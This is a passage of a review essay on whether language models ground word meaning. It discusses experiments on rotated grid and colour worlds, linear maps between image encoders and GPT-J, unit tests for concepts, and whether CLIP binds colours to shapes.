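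The models could only read text, so the world had to be represented as text. A grid world is a table of 0s with a single 1, and the position of the 1 determines the right word. If the 1 is in the top right corner, for example, the answer is "northeast". The researchers used 672 grids with up to eight rows and columns, along with six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top and bottom) and eight compass directions. For colours, they used 367 names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, so pure red is (255, 0, 0).

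The models learned the task in context. Each prompt listed examples of a world followed by its name, 20 for grids and about 60 for colours, and ended with a new world for the model to name. The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Top-1 accuracy measures how often a model's most probable answer is correct, and top-3 accuracy measures how often any of its three most probable answers is correct.

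GPT-3 had trained on a large part of the web, where tables of colour names and RGB codes are common, so it might have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by rotating the worlds. In a grid world turned by 90 degrees, every example of "north" might have the 1 on the right, so "south" has to be on the left. This makes every memorised pair wrong but keeps the relations between the directions. They rotated the colours within RGB space in a similar way, and for the spatial terms they swapped words such as "left" and "right". They also built random worlds, where they assigned names to points without preserving any relations. A model that relies on memorised pairs should do well only in the original world, while one that relies on relations should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one.

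The table shows GPT-3's top-1 accuracy in each world, together with its top-3 accuracy and its accuracy under a stricter scoring rule in the original world.

| Test | Original | Rotated | Random | Top-3, original | Exact match, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, all shown, new grids | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Directions, all shown, new grids | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
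| Directions missing from the examples | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Colours, examples mostly from one region | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Colours, examples from everywhere | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Diagonals, after north, south, east and west | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.23 | not reported |

In the first two tests, the examples included every name and only the grid was new. Random guessing would score 0.16 on spatial terms and 0.13 on directions. The GPT-2 models did no better than chance. GPT-3 did much better in both the original and the rotated worlds, so it had not just memorised which positions go with which words.

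If each name kept the same position throughout a prompt, the examples in the random worlds contained all the information needed, and a model that could learn any pairing from 20 examples would have done well. GPT-3 scored low, so it evidently depended on the pairing making sense.

### How much could be guessing

Patel and Pavlick were more interested in names that the examples left out. In one version, the prompt showed north, east and northeast, and they tested the model on directions elsewhere on the compass, such as south, west and southwest. GPT-3 scored 0.30, compared with 0.13 for guessing at random among all eight directions.

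That comparison is too easy, because a guesser could rule out the three names already in the examples, leaving five. One guess among five names is right 1/5 = 0.20 of the time, and three different guesses include the right name 3/5 = 0.60 of the time. GPT-3's first answer scored 0.30, somewhat better than such a guess, but its three answers together scored 0.60, which is no better than guessing.

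The scoring may account for some of the difference in the first answer. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the right one, as "green" is part of "dark green". If "south" also counted for "southwest", a random guess among the five names would be correct in 9 of the 25 combinations, or 0.36 of the time, assuming that all five come up equally often. GPT-3's accuracy on missing directions falls from 0.30 to 0.10 under exact matching, which suggests that partial answers did matter, although exact matching also rejects a correct answer followed by extra words. The last test in the table suggests that partial answers did not matter, because if "north" had counted for "northeast", choosing at random among the four names in the examples would have scored 0.50, and GPT-3 scored only 0.12. The chance level is therefore uncertain, between 0.20 and 0.36, and GPT-3's score of 0.30 lies within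 that range.

The results from the random world do rule out the simplest kind of guessing, which is to ignore the grid and pick any unused name. A model that guessed this way should do equally well in all three worlds, but GPT-3 scored only 0.08 in the random one, and 0.09 with three answers.

It does not rule out a slightly better strategy: repeating a name if the 1 is close to where it was in an example with that name, and otherwise picking an unused one. In the original and rotated worlds, the directions in the examples are next to each other and most of the missing ones are further away, so this strategy would usually lead to an unused name. In the random world the two groups are mixed together, so the model would often wrongly repeat the name of a nearby example, which could push its score below chance. The strategy requires knowledge of the compass words and of which positions are close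 together, but not that south is opposite north.

The wrong answers could distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-3 had learned the structure of the compass, it should rarely have answered "west" when the 1 was in the south. Patel and Pavlick analyse how far off the wrong answers were for colours, but not for directions.

The last test in the table bears most directly on compositionality. GPT-3 saw examples of north, south, east and west and had to name the diagonals. "Northeast" is made of "north" and "east", and its position combines theirs, so a model that represented the parts separately should be able to infer it. GPT-3 scored no better than chance. It named missing diagonals only when the examples included at least one other diagonal. Patel and Pavlick count this test as a failure for every model.

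### The colour scores

Lucky guesses are less likely with colours because there are hundreds of names. The paper's text gives GPT-3's top-1 accuracy on colours missing from the examples as over 40%, but its main table shows 0.23. The appendix lists a score of 0.42 for an easier test. In the main test, the examples are six primary and secondary colours plus 57 others from a single region of RGB space, such as shades of red, and the model has to name colours from elsewhere in the space. The easier test uses the same six colours plus 64 chosen at random from the whole space, so a test colour is more likely to be close to one in the prompt.

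Under exact matching both scores fall to 0.19, so the apparent advantage of the easier test came from credit for partial names. Many names in the dataset are a basic colour with a modifier (43 of them contain "dark"), and "green" counts as correct for "dark green" under the looser scoring. A model could therefore get credit by repeating the name of whichever of the six basic colours had the closest code. This works just as well in a rotated world, because the prompt gives the rotated codes. Rotation prevents a model from relying on pairs memorised during training, but not from copying names in the prompt. Patel and Pavlick say that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for these colours.

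Copying cannot explain the exact matches, since those names were not in the prompt. The accuracy of 0.19, and 0.20 in the rotated worlds, is far above the roughly 0.003 expected from choosing at random among 367 names. GPT-3 may have applied the difference between "red" and "dark red" to green, which would be a modest kind of composition. But it also had an exact-match accuracy of 0.08 in the random world, where the names of the missing colours should be impossible to predict. The paper does not explain this, so even the exact-match scores need some caution until someone does.

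GPT-3's mistakes were generally sensible. About 98% of its answers were words of the right kind, compared with 53% for the smallest GPT-2. Its colour answers were on average 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for random colour names. A typical mistake was "wine" for dark red. It would be useful to know how close a model could get by always giving the name of the nearest example.

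### What others have made of the results

Later authors have often read these results as strong evidence of structure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain why GPT-3 did as well on rotated colours as on the original ones, and that the natural alternative is a learned representation of colour space. The argument against a look-up table is convincing if the table is one memorised in training, but a learned representation doesn't follow so easily, because the prompt itself contains dozens of codes and names the model could use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that models which successfully predict unfamiliar colours and directions seem to reason in ways similar to people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2021 and 2022 studies together and takes the later one to show that the structure learned from text is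 isomorphic to that of the grounded domain. That claim is too strong, because the results show a partial match in colour and are ambiguous on missing directions.

Even a perfect score would not have refuted Bender and Koller, because their argument is about models that are never told what words refer to, and the examples in the prompt do this for some of the words. The results could still support the concession that knowledge from text makes meaning easier to learn afterwards. Bender and Koller might also object that a grid of 0s and 1s is just more text.

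GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models are far more capable. There is no known replication of the rotated worlds on models from 2025 or 2026, although there are related tests. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) also changes the axes of a map, but its prompts state the change and request the coordinates of objects. This tests whether the model can apply a given set of directions, not whether it can work one out from examples.

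Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, asked 28 models 5,760 questions about everyday situations. For example, some questions place a person on the east shore of a lake and ask which direction the lake is in. Guessing would score 0.125. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored highest at 0.92, up from 0.60 for the best model a year earlier. Almost all the models did better on the four main directions than on the diagonals. Accuracy also depended on whether the person was walking or riding a unicycle, which should make no difference. GPT-4.5 got every question about roads wrong and every other question right, and Cohn and Blackwell suspect that it had trained on their questions. Newer models handle ordinary directions much better than GPT-3 did, but these questions use the normal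 compass, so unlike tests that rotate the directions, they do not distinguish knowing how directions relate to one another from memorising facts.

Later papers also studied the match between spaces. Text can be misleading about colour, because people mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) still lists promising results from recent models for colour, taste, touch, smell and sound. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that better language models tend to represent the relations between concepts in similar ways. This similarity doesn't have to come from the world, since the models could all have learned the same habits of language, as Loyola and colleagues argue for colour.

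Neither study changed anything inside a model. The 2021 study measured vectors without checking whether the models used their colour structure, and the 2022 study measured answers without looking at the vectors. Both also relied on people to describe the world in numbers first, as CIELAB positions or RGB codes. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, by Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, avoided that step by comparing language models with networks that learn from images, and found a partial match between the two.

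## 2022 to 2024: Linear maps between image models and language models

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, also compared language models with networks that learn from images. They connected the two with a single matrix and tested whether a text-only language model could then describe photographs.

### Captions through a single matrix

The language model was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The other half was an image encoder, a network that turns an image into one or more vectors of features. Both were frozen, meaning that training did not change their weights. The only part that learned was a matrix *P* between them:

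$$p_i = P v_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, k$$

Here $v_i$ is one of the image's feature vectors, and $p_i$ has 4,096 entries, the same number as GPT-J's word vectors. GPT-J receives $p_1$ to $p_k$ in place of the vectors for the first words of a text. Such inputs are called soft prompts because they occupy the same space as word vectors but don't correspond to actual words.

The researchers trained *P* on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million images with captions. If the caption's tokens are $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, training adjusts *P* to increase

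$$\sum_j \log p(t_j \mid p_1, \ldots, p_k, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

which is high when GPT-J, given the image's soft prompts and the caption so far, predicts each next token well. Training ran for 15,000 steps, with 2,048 examples in each.

Earlier systems had connected language models to images, but they trained parts of the two networks or put a more complicated network between them. A deep network in the middle could do much of the translation itself. A linear map is more limited because it can rotate, stretch or flatten the space but must always satisfy *P*(*a* + *b*) = *P*(*a*) + *P*(*b*). If replacing a cat with a dog shifts the image vector in the same way in a kitchen and in a garden, the soft prompt will also shift in the same way in both. If an encoder gives hippos and elephants the same vector, no linear map can separate them. Merullo and colleagues therefore reason that if GPT-J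 can describe images through such a map, the two networks must already have organised their concepts in similar ways.

### Three image models

The three encoders differed in how much language had shaped their training. BEIT learned to predict hidden parts of images, without any language data. NF-ResNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories taken from WordNet, a taxonomy of English words. Its training data contained no sentences, but the training rewarded it for separating things with different names. CLIP learned to match images with full captions.

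The table shows results on COCO (a standard set of everyday photographs), question answering, and a test on pictures of animals. CIDEr-D scores a caption higher when it shares informative words with captions written by people. CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits the image, so a caption that calls a pool a lake still gets some credit. Because CLIP computes this score, it may favour captions based on CLIP's features. The question-answering prompt included four solved examples.

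| Image encoder | Language in its training | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("blind") | – | – | – | 37.0% | – |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | none | 4.8 | 49.5 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 63.6 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | category labels | 36.2 | 68.9 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | category labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
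| CLIP | full captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 40.3% | 59% |

For comparison, the researchers trained their own version of MAGMA, an earlier system that also uses CLIP and GPT-J but trains parts of both. This version scored 47.5 on CIDEr-D, below the 54.9 for the frozen models, and answered 41.5% of the questions correctly. Training more of the system therefore brought little benefit.

Captions were better when the encoder's training had involved more language. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of BEIT, which have the same architecture. Fine-tuning on category labels more than doubled the CIDEr-D score, but the original BEIT, which had no linguistic training, still did far better than the random encoder.

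On question answering, GPT-J did better on average with no image than with BEIT's features, but the effect varied widely by kind of question. On questions starting "what sport is", accuracy rose from 22.0% without an image to 36.6% with BEIT, about the same as with NF-ResNet, so BEIT's features evidently give GPT-J some information about a scene. On questions starting "how many", accuracy fell from 33.6% without an image to 18.8% with BEIT and 23.3% with CLIP.

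### Similar things with the wrong names

Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT transfers visual properties much better than exact categories. In an example from Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), GPT-J calls a tennis racket a baseball bat. BEIT's training did not require it to distinguish things that look alike but have different names. Linear probes trained directly on BEIT's features also tended to do worse on fine-grained categories, so the information was probably missing from BEIT rather than lost in the linear map.

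The animal test used about 37,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, each with a list of 85 properties such as claws and stripes. BEIT rarely led to the right name, but the wrong names were about as close to the right one as those from the other encoders. Average closeness in WordNet's taxonomy, where identical words score 1, was 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for NF-ResNet and 0.80 for CLIP. With BEIT, the animal that GPT-J most often confused with the right one shared 62% of its properties, compared with 68% for NF-ResNet and 59% for CLIP.

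The taxonomy scores are less impressive than they look because all 50 animals are mammals, and WordNet places any two of them fairly close together. The appendix lists a random baseline for each animal, presumably the score for naming an arbitrary animal, and it is usually between 0.71 and 0.80. BEIT scored below the baseline for blue whales and humpback whales.

The COCO captions provide better evidence because their nouns are more varied. The similarity expected by chance is only about 0.4, and BEIT did about as well as or better than the other encoders on four of five groups of nouns. Given a picture of a bus, for instance, GPT-J might name a different vehicle.

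### What the linear map can show

*P* learned from captions which images go with which words, so GPT-J did not learn this connection from text. For BEIT, *P* has 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, weights. With the random encoder, the same training on the same captions produced almost no relevant descriptions, so captions are not enough if the image features are uninformative.

But this control changes only the image side, so it doesn't test whether GPT-J's own organisation of concepts matters. If dogs, cats and buses each have a distinct direction in the image features, a matrix can send each direction to whatever prompt makes GPT-J write the right word, even if GPT-J arranges the three concepts quite differently. With 1,024 dimensions, there is room for many such arbitrary matches. BEIT's near misses don't rule this out, because images with similar features would still produce similar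 prompts. A stronger test would use concepts that never appeared in the training captions, since arbitrary matches for other concepts wouldn't help with a new one. Merullo and colleagues did not hold out concepts like this.

Merullo and colleagues also compared the spaces without the map, using representational similarity analysis, as in the colour study. For ten kinds of animal, GPT-J's similarities correlated very weakly with those of the image encoders. They doubt that the measure is informative, because it also made BEIT look unusually similar to the random network, which performed far worse. The comparison also calls for caution because they represented each caption by GPT-J's final activation at its last token, which is mainly used to predict the next token, whereas the soft prompts enter the network at its input. The negative result is therefore weak, but it leaves the map as the main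 evidence for shared structure.

GPT-J may also add details that the prompt didn't convey. If the prompt conveys only a beach, GPT-J may mention someone building a sandcastle and happen to be correct. Merullo and colleagues call this "LM runoff" and consider it a limited problem. The blind model controls for it in question answering but not in captioning. Runoff could also affect the animal test, since GPT-J might name a grassland animal when the prompt conveyed only a grassy plain.

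The comparison also didn't control for prompt length. BEIT supplied 196 soft prompts per image, CLIP 144 and NF-ResNet 2. Length could explain part of CLIP's advantage over NF-ResNet. It is less likely to explain BEIT's poor results, unless long prompts are harmful, and it doesn't explain why BEIT improved so much after fine-tuning.

### Rotating one space onto the other

Li and colleagues, at the University of Copenhagen and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, ran a test that did hold out concepts. They also removed text generation from the experiment, so the language model could not fill in details. They compared 14 language models, from small versions of BERT to OPT with 30 billion parameters, with 14 vision models.

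For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images and a language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They then used 70% of the concepts to find the best match between the two spaces. If *A* holds the image vectors of these concepts and *B* the word vectors, the map is

$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert RA - B \rVert_F$$

The double bars denote the total mismatch, and the condition on *R* allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve every distance and angle, so *R* cannot send each concept to an arbitrary place, which makes the test stricter than one that allows any matrix. When one space had more dimensions than the other, the researchers reduced it first.

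For the remaining concepts, the researchers rotated the image vector into the language space and looked for the right name among 79,059 candidates. With the best pair of models, the right name was among the 100 nearest candidates for 64.1% of the concepts, among the nearest ten for about a third, and the nearest of all for about one in 20. Choosing at random would put the right name in the top 100 only 0.15% of the time. Using only word length and frequency gave 0.6%, and matching a language model with a shuffled copy of itself gave 0.1%.

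An arbitrary set of matches could not produce this result, so the two kinds of model share some structure, but the agreement is coarse. Li and colleagues say that a neighbourhood of 100 names corresponds roughly to a broad class of meaning. Some neighbours are unrelated in meaning. The names nearest to images of a royal palm include "coconut palm" and "palm tree", but also "palazzo", "palisades" and "paladins", which have little in common with "palm" beyond their first letters.

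Larger language models matched the vision models better, and the size of the vision model mattered less. The match was worse for words with several meanings. With the best pair of models, the correct name ranked in the top 100 for 57.2% of names with one meaning but only 25.4% of those with four or more. A map learned from nouns also worked to some extent for verbs and adjectives, although that test had only 1,690 candidate words.

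Li and colleagues argue that only the world could have made the two kinds of model similar, since they learned from independent data. This claim is too strong for ResNet, the most successful vision model, because it trained on category labels. The MAE models are a better test because they learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, much like BEIT. When paired with the largest OPT, the largest MAE still put the right name in the top 100 about 55% of the time. Even here, language had some influence on the comparison, because the researchers averaged the images within named categories, which people had defined in advance.

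The study is also relevant to a less famous thought experiment from Bender and Koller's paper, in which a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect them, and then has to answer questions about a photograph. Li and colleagues say that Bender and Koller's argument fails if someone can align the two spaces with little or no supervision. They did so with little supervision, as 297 matched pairs were enough to do much better than chance, but every method they tried without matched pairs failed. Bender and Koller's model has no such pairs, so the study does not refute the thought experiment, although it matters that so few pairs are needed.

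These results support the idea that models trained on different kinds of data converge on similar representations as they improve. Li and colleagues report that their findings corroborate a similar hypothesis from Huh and colleagues (2024). Loyola and colleagues found that newer models match human colour perception only weakly, which is less encouraging but compatible with these results. The colour test depends on fine distinctions within a single category, whereas placing a palm near other plants requires only broad categories. The colour test also compares language models with human perception rather than with vision models.

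### Whether matching structure is enough for reference

Even a perfect structural match might not show that a model's representations refer to anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses the linear-map experiments and the earlier work on colours and directions, and argues that structure alone is insufficient for reference because structural matches are too easy to find. For example, five points in a row match the order of five colours in a rainbow, but they match five houses on a street equally well. Something else has to determine which the points represent.

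They think a representation must also meet two other conditions. It must carry information about its object through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Learning or selection must also have given it the function of carrying that information. A representation can be wrong because it has this function, which smoke lacks. For example, neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for it, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

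Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only language model can meet both conditions. The model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned about it from others. Next-token prediction alone does not seem to provide the right function, since success depends only on which token comes next. Fine-tuning on human feedback may provide it, because raters reward true statements, and whether a statement is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a weaker claim for in-context learning, where examples in the prompt can temporarily set a standard of this kind.

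Adding images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. Its words would be richly connected to sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording. On this view, connecting GPT-J to an image encoder with a linear map isn't enough to ground it. The caption training might help provide the right kind of history, but it changed only the map, not GPT-J.

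In a later post on The Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction may be enough in some formal domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to represent the board because doing so improves its predictions. They find robots more interesting than models that only receive images, because a robot's training can select internal states that help it act successfully. In the comments, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. This is a difficult case for the theory, because its defenders must either accept that such controllers have representations or explain why they don't.

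Other authors deny that text can ground words. *Language writ large* holds that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, which connects people's words to things through perception and action. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* says that the components of a model's vectors connect only to other symbols, and that even adding sensors leaves a major gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that sensory representations need grounding too, so connecting words to them is not enough to ground the words.

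Pavlick approaches the question differently because she wants to know whether language models could be good models of how people understand language. She argues that grounding doesn't obviously matter for that purpose. In conceptual role semantics, a philosophical tradition, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role in thought and inference. For example, the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is meaningful although nobody has met the baby. For those who think meaning does require a connection to the world, she offers much the same argument as Coelho Mollo and Millière, but her example is her grandmother Jean rather than uranium. Readers who have never met Jean Pavlick can still refer to her, because they learned the name from someone who has.

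She then proposes testing empirically whether a mapping between an ungrounded model's concepts and a grounded model's concepts preserves every concept and relation. If it does, any computation in one space could in principle have an equivalent in the other, and there would be little basis for saying that grounding makes a difference. If the spaces differ, data from people should eventually show which is the better model of the mind. She considers the linear-map results encouraging but says they are new and the debate is still open.

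The objection about five points in a row shows that structure doesn't determine what a representation refers to. That doesn't refute Pavlick's proposal, because she is asking whether reference would make any difference to how well a model explains human understanding. A more serious problem is that the evidence falls well short of her standard. The best rotation found the exact name about 5% of the time, and GPT-J named the right animal 13% of the time when given BEIT's features. Some of this may reflect the limitations of particular vision models, since neither experiment had a grounded model with humanlike concepts for comparison.

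Pavlick's group had also trained similar models with and without video and found no measurable difference between them. This result favors her side, but she does not treat it as evidence that grounding is unnecessary, because the data came only from cooking videos and the researchers might have combined language and video badly. She also says that matching representations would be only a first step, since researchers would still need to show that grounded and ungrounded systems perform equivalent computations on them.

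## 2022 to 2024: Turning a theory of concepts into tests

The experiments with linear maps compared how different networks arrange concepts, on the assumption that networks have them. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) asked what a network must do to count as having concepts. They took their standard from Fodor, who had argued for decades that networks are poor models of the mind, and turned it into experiments that a network could pass or fail.

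### Fodor's conditions

In a 1998 book, Fodor set out five conditions that a theory of concepts has to meet:

- Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of each other, and a complex concept gets its content from its parts.
- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so two people can have the very same concept.

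Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. They borrowed their format from software engineering, where a unit test is a short check that one piece of a program meets its specification. Their specification requires four operations, which turn an image into an internal vector, name the image from that vector, detect whether the vector contains a given concept, and remove a concept from it. The system can store explicit symbols or only numbers, as long as the operations behave as they would in a symbolic system.

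They assume Fodor's theory for the sake of argument, without claiming it is correct, and ask whether networks fit it. This is a narrower question than whether networks are like people.

### Eighteen made-up names

The images show small arrangements of shapes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each name stands for a combination of a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon), a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, is a horizontal layout of ovals with clean strokes. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 names, with 1,000 training images for each. The training labels don't identify the shape, layout or stroke separately, so a network could in principle learn 18 unrelated patterns.

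The researchers tested five image encoders. Three were pretrained and kept frozen: two versions of CLIP and a residual network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The other two started from random weights and learned only from these images. In each case, a linear classifier predicted the name from the encoder's output, and the concept detectors were linear probes.

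To remove a concept, they used a method called iterative nullspace projection. Suppose a linear classifier tells clean strokes from fuzzy ones by looking along a direction *w* in the encoder's output *h*. The method flattens that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The new vector *h′* has no component along *w*, so this classifier can no longer distinguish the strokes. The method can repeat the process with another classifier trained on *h′*, but the main results come from a single round.

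| Test | Fodor's condition | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Concepts apply to things and are public | Name images by shape, layout and stroke, whatever else changes | About 98% correct, but lower when colour is a misleading clue |
| Reuse | Concepts are constituents | Let a single detector find "vertical" in unfamiliar combinations | Well above chance |
| Modularity | Concepts are constituents | Keep shape and stroke intact when the researchers remove layout | Mostly passed |
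| Causality | Concepts are causes | Stop distinguishing layouts in its names when the researchers remove layout | All five encoders failed |

For the grounding test, the researchers drew 1,000 scenes in all 18 versions, keeping object positions and sizes the same so that only the relevant properties differed. They also built a harder version in which each name usually came with its own colour. Even when 99% of the training images had the matching colour, systems with pretrained encoders named about 75% of images correctly when the colours did not match. The grounding test was the only one of the four on which pretraining clearly helped.

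People did worse than the networks. After 150 online participants had seen three examples of each class, their majority answer matched the intended name 63% of the time. Their errors often came from confusing clean edges with fuzzy ones. Lovering and Pavlick argue that perceiving is different from having a concept, since someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat.

The reuse test comes from an argument in Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times. In the strictest version of the test, the researchers trained a layout detector on three classes that all had clean ovals and differed only in layout, then tried it on the other classes. Accuracy was around 75%, compared with 33% for guessing layout or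 shape and 50% for guessing stroke. It rose when the researchers trained the detectors on more varied combinations. The strict version also gave some evidence against modularity, because removing one property sometimes made another harder to detect.

### Why the causal test stayed open

If the researchers had succeeded in removing layout, the classifier would still have distinguished a dax from a blick, which has a different shape, but not from a slup, which differs only in layout. Instead, it still identified the layout far more often than chance. Further rounds of removal made it worse at identifying every property, including those the researchers were trying to preserve.

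Lovering and Pavlick suggest that an encoder may represent both the parts and the whole, with a separate symbol for "dax", and that the classifier uses only that symbol. Whether this fits Fodor's theory depends on whether the parts produce the whole inside the network.

The removal is also open to doubt. The classifier has access only to the altered vector, so if it still gets the layout right, the vector must still contain the layout. The method stopped a probe from reading this information but didn't remove it. This also weakens the result on modularity, because a network could store layout in several directions, and removing just one of them might easily leave shape and stroke intact. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they can't tell whether the problem lies in the representations or in the removal method.

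Another problem is that the three pretrained encoders had never learned the made-up names, so the researchers trained a classifier to supply them. A failure therefore shows how this classifier uses the encoder's output, which may differ from how the encoder itself uses its concepts.

The researchers looked for the missing causal link across layers, since early layers might represent "oval" and "horizontal" and later ones might combine them into "dax". If so, the classifier at a given layer should choose the right name about as often as all three probes at that layer are right together. If each probe were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the name would be right about 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The overall accuracies roughly followed this pattern, and the names became readable only after the parts did. But the probes and the classifier made errors on different images. If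 a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, the classifier at that layer should have chosen the name for rectangles, and most of the networks showed little sign of this before the final layer. This mismatch isn't decisive, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same uncertain information.

In her 2023 article on symbols and grounding, Pavlick accepts that symbol-like representations could be a mere by-product if they have no causal role. Her evidence for such a role comes mainly from newer methods. In one study, researchers edited a language model so that it identified Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and its predictions about his professional accomplishments changed accordingly. She cautions that these methods are very new and that each study needs scrutiny.

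### Red cubes and blue spheres

A dax is just three properties in one place, so the unit tests never required a network to keep track of which property belongs to what. Now take a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and another of a blue cube and a red sphere. They contain the same colours and the same shapes. A network that represented each picture by adding up its concepts would give both the same vector:

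$$red + blue + cube + sphere$$

Binding means representing which concepts go together. Smolensky's tensor product would do this by multiplying each colour by its shape and then adding the results. A red cube and a blue sphere would give *red* ⊗ *cube* + *blue* ⊗ *sphere*, which is different from *blue* ⊗ *cube* + *red* ⊗ *sphere*.

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP can bind concepts. CLIP turns a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs to make matching vectors similar. For each computer-generated picture, the researchers compared one correct phrase with four wrong ones and counted the phrase whose vector was most similar to the picture's as CLIP's answer.

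Pictures with a single object don't require binding, because there is only one colour and one shape to find. For pictures with two objects, two of the wrong phrases swapped the objects' colours and shapes. If the picture showed a red cube and a yellow sphere and the right answer was "yellow sphere", these two were "yellow cube" and "red sphere". A model that knew only which colours and shapes were present could rule out the other two wrong phrases, and would be right a third of the time by guessing among the remaining three. The third set used spatial relations, so a model had to choose "cylinder left of cube" over "cube left of cylinder" and "cylinder right of cube".

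The researchers also replaced CLIP's text encoder with models from compositional distributional semantics, which uses explicit rules to build phrase vectors from word vectors. They trained these models to match CLIP's fixed image vectors. The table shows accuracy on combinations missing from the training set, except in the column marked "training". Unmodified CLIP was not trained on these pictures.

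| Text model | How it represents "red cube" | One object | Two objects (training) | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | its own text encoder | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | its own text encoder | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, only word vectors tuned | its own text encoder | 88.7% | 37.6% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Addition | *red* + *cube* | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
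| Multiplication | the two vectors, entry by entry | 5.4% | 86.7% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Circular convolution | a scrambled product of the two | 4.1% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Type-logical | a matrix for *red* times *cube* | 0.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Role-filler | each word combined with its role, then added | 80.6% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

CLIP's 31.4% accuracy with two objects is close to the one-third expected from a model that recognises the colours and shapes but pairs them at random. Only 1.5% of its errors had both the colour and the shape wrong, which also fits this explanation.

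CLIP's score of zero on relations can't come from guessing. The test images all showed a cylinder in front of a cube, and CLIP always chose one of the phrases that put the cube in front, probably because it scores certain phrases higher regardless of how the objects are arranged. The models that combine words by addition, multiplication or convolution ignore word order, so they give "cylinder left of cube" and "cube left of cylinder" the same vector. If such a model chooses at random between "left" and "right", and then between two identical vectors, it will be right a quarter of the time, as these three were.

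In several cases, training lowered performance on new combinations to far below chance. The models had probably learned to avoid phrases that were never the right answer in training. On relations, almost all of the type-logical model's errors were phrases that had been right answers during training.

### What the structured models can tell us

Lewis and colleagues conclude from the failure of the structured models that CLIP's image vectors are poorly suited to compositional meaning. For two of those models there is a simpler explanation. Let *v* be the vector for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and suppose that a model represents each phrase by adding a colour vector and a shape vector. If the phrase vectors have about the same length, "red cube" beats "red sphere" only if

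$$v \cdot cube > v \cdot sphere$$

and "blue sphere" beats "blue cube" only if

$$v \cdot sphere > v \cdot cube$$

They can't both be true, so addition cannot solve this task however good the image vectors are. The role-filler model, though based on Smolensky's work, has the same problem because it binds "red" to "adjective", while the task requires binding "red" to "cube". Colours always fill the adjective role and shapes always fill the noun role, so combining a word with its role only replaces each word's fixed vector with another fixed vector before the model adds them.

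The type-logical model, which can give every combination its own vector, reached 99.4% on the two-object training pictures. This suggests that CLIP's image vectors contain at least some information about which colour goes with which shape, although nothing the model learned carried over to new combinations.

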